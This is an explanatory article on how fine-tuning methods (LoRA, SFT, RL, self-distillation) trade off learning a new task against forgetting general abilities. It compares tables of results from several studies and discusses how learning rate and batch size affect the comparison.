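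### Does LoRA still forget less when it learns as much?

In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues disputed the idea that LoRA has to learn less. They concluded in "LoRA Without Regret", an article in Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* series, that LoRA can match full fine-tuning when its settings are right. It needs about 67% of the computation, according to Hugging Face's guide of the same title, which explains how to reproduce the results. In RL on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. Schulman's explanation is that each attempt in RL gives the model very little information, so a tiny addition to the weights can hold it.

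These results concern learning on the target task. If LoRA learns less only when its settings are poor, we still need to know whether it forgets less when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. In Biderman and colleagues' code runs, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less. In PEFT-Arena's RL runs, LoRA and full fine-tuning gained and lost similar amounts. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Shuttleworth and colleagues, which found that LoRA often, but not always, forgets less than full fine-tuning. With some settings, LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights that don't line up with the pretrained ones, and these directions cause the forgetting.

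Sliwa and colleagues treat forgetting under LoRA as a problem that still needs solving. Their method, LaLoRA, penalizes changes to the LoRA weights that matter most for old abilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\mu_i)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the target data. $\theta_i$ is a LoRA weight, $\mu_i$ is its value before training, and $F_i$ is its importance to old tasks, as in the weighted distance $D_F$. $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. They calculate $F_i$ from one small batch from each of three commonsense and science benchmarks.

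Llama-3.2-3B was trained on GSM8K with rank 16 and three seeds. The table compares LaLoRA with plain LoRA and with a simpler penalty that treats every weight as equally important.

| Method | General score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Equal penalty, set for learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Equal penalty, set for retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, set for learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
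| LaLoRA, set for retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |

(The paper's text gives 65.9% for the last general score, but the reported 4-point improvement over plain LoRA fits 64.9%.)

Plain LoRA clearly forgot more than necessary, since even the equal penalty kept 2.4 more points without lowering the GSM8K score. The importance weights made little difference at the settings chosen for learning. At the settings chosen for retention, LaLoRA scored 5.6 points higher on GSM8K than the equal penalty did, although the equal penalty's score varied by 3.6 points between seeds.

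LaLoRA's importance weights came from the same three benchmarks used to measure forgetting, which favours the method. When Sliwa and colleagues used only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge for the weights, LaLoRA still protected all three scores. But all three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so this doesn't show that it would protect an ability such as coding. The main experiment also has no full fine-tuning run, so it can't show whether LaLoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning.

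### The evidence that RL forgets less than SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the trade-offs of RL and SFT over many settings in the language-model experiments behind their KL law. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. RL used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, SFT used answers from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

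They trained dozens of models, kept those within two points of each method's Pareto frontier, and fitted a curve to them. As RL models improved on the new task, their scores on the six general benchmarks hardly changed. SFT models' scores fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. On chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some old abilities at first but lost them quickly as they approached their highest scores on the new task. The methods differed in the same way when a robot-control model was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

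Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain why RL forgot less. The listed settings allow up to 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL, which gave SFT more chances to find a good trade-off. RL's learning rates, from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, also fall within SFT's range, so a lower learning rate alone doesn't account for the difference.

Chen and colleagues tested more models (two Llama and two Qwen, with 1 to 8 billion parameters) but used fewer settings for each. They took the SFT answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and kept only the correct ones. The table gives the target gain and then the general drop for the two larger models. REINFORCE is a simpler RL method that doesn't compare each answer with others to the same question.

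| Model and target | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

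GRPO lost at most 3.4 points, while SFT lost between 5.6 and 38.5. SFT learned more on IFEval, so a user who cared only about that target might still prefer it. On Countdown, however, GRPO learned far more and lost nothing. In an extra test of conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL.

### Why training on the model's own answers might help

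Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on answers the current model generates, often includes a KL penalty, and weights each answer by its advantage (its reward relative to the group's average). Chen and colleagues tested which of these differences accounts for the reduced forgetting.

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues' RL runs had no such penalty, which also suggests that RL doesn't depend on it.

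The test of whether the advantage reduces forgetting is less convincing. REINFORCE forgot little without it, but this could be because it also learned less than GRPO in every row of the table. On Llama and IFEval, the two methods learned about the same amount and REINFORCE forgot more than twice as much, so the advantage may help somewhat.

Shenfeld and colleagues separated the source of the answers from the use of wrong ones. On the chemistry task they compared four methods:

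| Source of the answers | Trains on correct answers only | Also trains against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model as it trains | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| A fixed external set | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO, a preference method, raises the probability of good answers relative to bad ones. REINFORCE preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Where the answers came from therefore affected forgetting more than whether training used wrong ones.

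The answers can be somewhat out of date. Chen and colleagues also generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, then ran ordinary SFT on the correct ones. On two Qwen models, this matched or beat standard SFT on the target task and caused little or no forgetting. It takes less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step.

A possible explanation is that RL changes the model's answers no more than it has to. For RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is

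$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$, which multiplies the weight of a correct answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The ideal result is almost exactly the starting model with its wrong answers removed.

For example, suppose a model solves a problem by a short method 40% of the time and a long method 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Removing the wrong answers leaves 80% short and 20% long. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If SFT instead teaches the model to use the long method every time, accuracy is also 100%, but the divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the 80/20 split has the smallest divergence of any distribution with no wrong answers. They also prove that RL ends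 at the closest perfect model, but only under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

One of Chen and colleagues' own results is hard to fit into this explanation. In Self-SFT, they fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers. These answers were a sample from the closest perfect distribution, so training on them should have caused little forgetting. But the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU. Training hard on a fixed sample may have taught the model to repeat those particular answers rather than match the distribution they came from. If so, the training settings mattered as well as the source of the data.

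### A model with two peaks

SFT and RL also minimize KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to a good answer. RL minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which penalizes a model for giving answers that the ideal model would not. One might therefore expect RL to cause more forgetting, because the model can concentrate on one kind of good answer and stop giving the others.

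Chen and colleagues explain why the opposite can happen by representing answers as points on a line, with old knowledge as a peak on the left and the new task as a peak on the right. They measure learning and forgetting by how much the model's curve overlaps each peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stop training when the overlap with the new peak has risen by 0.9.

If the model has only one peak, that peak has to leave the old position to reach the new one. In this case SFT forgets slightly less than RL (a drop of 0.64 compared with 0.70) because it stretches the peak over both positions.

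In the more realistic version, the model starts with two peaks. The left one holds 75% of the probability and sits close to the old target. The right one is at 0.5 on the line, and the new target is at 3.5. SFT's training examples all come from the new target, so the model stretches its right peak and then moves probability over from the left, losing 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak. RL slides the right peak across and leaves the left one almost unchanged.

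In this model, RL protects against forgetting when the right-hand peak starts 3 units from its target, but begins to cause forgetting when the peak starts 4 to 6 units away. RL might also cause forgetting in a language model that almost never produces anything like a good answer to the new task.

The simulation illustrates the idea but isn't strong evidence about language models. It puts old and new knowledge in one probability distribution, so they compete for probability. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so a better answer about contracts doesn't take probability away from an answer about arithmetic. Old answers change because the prompts share weights, and the simulation leaves out this sharing. The learning rate is a problem even in the simulation, because SFT forgot heavily at a rate of 0.15 and failed to learn the new peak at 0.01, and Chen and colleagues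 tried no rates in between.

### Retuning SFT for retention

Several researchers have argued that poor settings cause SFT's heavy forgetting. According to Joshi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues showed in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026) that smaller learning rates can reduce the loss of general ability while keeping similar performance on the new task. Joshi and colleagues then tested whether smaller learning rates would change the comparison between SFT and methods that train on the model's own answers.

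They reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with three seeds each. They first used SFT settings close to the originals, then lowered the learning rate by a factor of 5 or 10 and cut the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) from 128 to 16 or 32. The table lists the gain on the target task, followed by the drop in general performance.

| Model and target | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
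|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |
| Average | 15.6 / 25.9 | 15.3 / 1.9 | 15.9 / 0.9 |

With the original settings, SFT lost 25 points more than GRPO on average. Gentler settings cut the gap to 1 point and hardly changed SFT's average gain. On the larger model, SFT forgot slightly less than GRPO.

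Chen and colleagues had also tried a learning rate ten times lower. At that rate, Self-SFT forgot less but couldn't reach the same target score, even with ten passes instead of two. The batch size may explain the different result. Going from 128 examples to 16 gives eight times as many updates per pass, so small steps can still add up to a large change. The two tests also used different training answers.

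The original learning rate is uncertain. Chen and colleagues' paper gives $5\times10^{-6}$ for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Joshi and colleagues used $5\times10^{-5}$, citing the released training script. The higher rate is more plausible for SFT, because Joshi and colleagues reproduced the heavy forgetting with it, while their SFT run at $5\times10^{-6}$ lost only 1.6 points.

These reruns don't show that SFT is as good as RL when both are well tuned, because Joshi and colleagues ran GRPO at only one setting per case, and it might also have improved with tuning. They left out Countdown, where GRPO had its largest advantage in learning, because the released SFT answers contain no reasoning. That decision is reasonable, but the missing reasoning also casts doubt on the original Countdown result, since the RL model could work through a puzzle before answering, while SFT taught the model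 to give only the answer. That habit might also explain why the Llama model lost every conversation after SFT on Countdown.

Joshi and colleagues' main experiment compares SFT with SDFT, a self-distillation method that also trains on the model's current answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, which made 21 combinations for SFT. The table shows the runs they selected by gain minus drop. For tool use, they had to select on the test questions because there were too few to split.

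| Model and target | SFT gain / drop | SDFT gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| 7B, tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| 7B, bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |
| 14B, chemistry | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
| 14B, tool use | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| 14B, bar exam | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

SFT is competitive on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot less at both model sizes, so tuning didn't remove its advantage there.

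Shenfeld and colleagues reported that high accuracy on the same chemistry task required substantial forgetting, even with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. Their sweep included the learning rate and batch size that Joshi and colleagues later selected, so a lack of gentle settings doesn't explain the disagreement. It may partly reflect how far each team pushed the target score. Joshi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter SFT run with the highest chemistry score beat their preferred run by only 2.2 points on chemistry but lost 7.1 more points of general ability. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that SFT's forgetting accelerates near its best target scores.

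The small average drops also include some larger drops on individual benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter SFT run on chemistry lost 9.0 points on IFEval, but its average drop was only 1.4, partly because it gained 5.8 points in code. SDFT lost 15.6 points on IFEval in the same comparison. If instruction following matters more than the average, both models show serious forgetting, and SFT is the better choice.

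Joshi and colleagues found similar results when they trained models on chemistry and then on tool use. With a high learning rate in the second stage, the SFT model forgot much of the chemistry. When they lowered the learning rate from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $1\times10^{-5}$ and the batch size from 32 to 16, the SFT model learned tool use and kept both its chemistry and its general abilities about as well as the SDFT model did. Small differences in tool-use scores mean little, however, because the test has only 97 questions, so each is worth about one percentage point.

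### When a lower learning rate makes things worse

A lower learning rate doesn't always protect a model's general abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a short run at a lower rate damaged them more. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw pretrained model, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning.

| Learning rate and length of training | MATH-500 | IFEval |
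|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.8% | 64.2% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$, one pass | 90.5% | 54.3% |
| $1\times10^{-5}$, one pass | 82.2% | 40.5% |
| $1\times10^{-5}$, two passes | 88.9% | 41.6% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$, eight passes | 95.1% | 68.9% |

After one pass, the model with the lower rate had learned less mathematics and lost 23.7 points on IFEval, compared with 9.9 at the higher rate. A second pass brought its mathematics score close to the other model's, but its IFEval score barely changed. The difference in IFEval losses therefore remains when the runs are compared at roughly equal mathematics scores.

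Checkpoints from the eight-pass run suggest why. Averaged over three seeds, the IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 35.6% in the first 20 training steps. It then rose to 58.2% by the end of the first pass (step 80) and to 68.4% by the end of the eighth. Each run at the lower rate probably ended before the model's score had recovered.

Much of the dip looks like failed elicitation. At step 20, the model's replies to IFEval prompts averaged 28,300 tokens, up from 3,700 before training, and the test cut replies off at 32,768 tokens. The model had learned to reason at length before it learned when to stop. As training continued, the replies shrank to their original length and the score recovered, even though the training data covered only mathematics.

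Ren and colleagues found the same dip when they kept the learning rate constant, so the usual gradual lowering of the rate didn't cause it. But the recovery was incomplete in some other models. After eight passes, Granite-4.1-8B had fallen from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, and InternLM2.5-20B from 51.1% to 46.9%. Resistance to harmful requests also weakened, despite broad gains in reasoning. Overtraining, with a constant rate of $1\times10^{-4}$ for 16 passes, lowered scores on most benchmarks, including mathematics.

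The training answers mattered as much as the schedule. When Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning from the answers and kept only the final worked solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score rose to 71.7% after eight passes. With NuminaMath, whose solutions they consider lower in quality, the score fell to 52.8%.

These results differ from Joshi and colleagues' partly because the starting models differ. Joshi and colleagues trained models that already followed instructions on tasks they could learn in two passes, while Ren and colleagues taught a base model a new way of answering, which took much longer. A short SFT run on long reasoning may therefore exaggerate how much forgetting SFT has to cause. This could affect Shenfeld and colleagues' mathematics comparison, where the SFT model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning for only one or two passes. But their model was much smaller, and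 Ren and colleagues found that weaker models benefited less from long training.

### What survives tuning

The best-supported finding is that methods which train on the model's current answers are less sensitive to their settings. Shenfeld and colleagues' RL models kept their old abilities while their target scores rose. Joshi and colleagues found that SDFT had a wider range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting than SFT, and usually lost less when the rate was too high, though its most aggressive runs also lost a lot. After tuning, SDFT still had an advantage on the bar exam, and GRPO still had smaller losses on the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

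The size of RL's advantage depends heavily on the training settings. A 25-point difference shrank to 1 point when SFT used a lower learning rate and smaller batches, so the settings accounted for most of it. Similarly, the 33.2-point average loss in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* comes mainly from published models, so it reflects their developers' training choices, and other settings might have caused less forgetting.

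LoRA's advantage is less certain. When trained on code, it forgot less than full fine-tuning that had learned the same amount, but on mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Even on code, full fine-tuning might retain as much as LoRA if it used a lower learning rate. Joshi and colleagues list low-rank fine-tuning among the cases that still need testing with settings chosen for both gains on the new task and retention of earlier abilities.

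For the contract company, carefully tuned SFT is the natural place to start, because RL needs a reliable way to score answers and no simple program can judge a contract clause. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and searching for the highest learning rate that keeps the general drop within 2 points. On their three tasks, this search took four runs instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best combined score on the bar exam. If the general drop is still too large, the company could try SDFT, which costs about 1.9 times as much to train.
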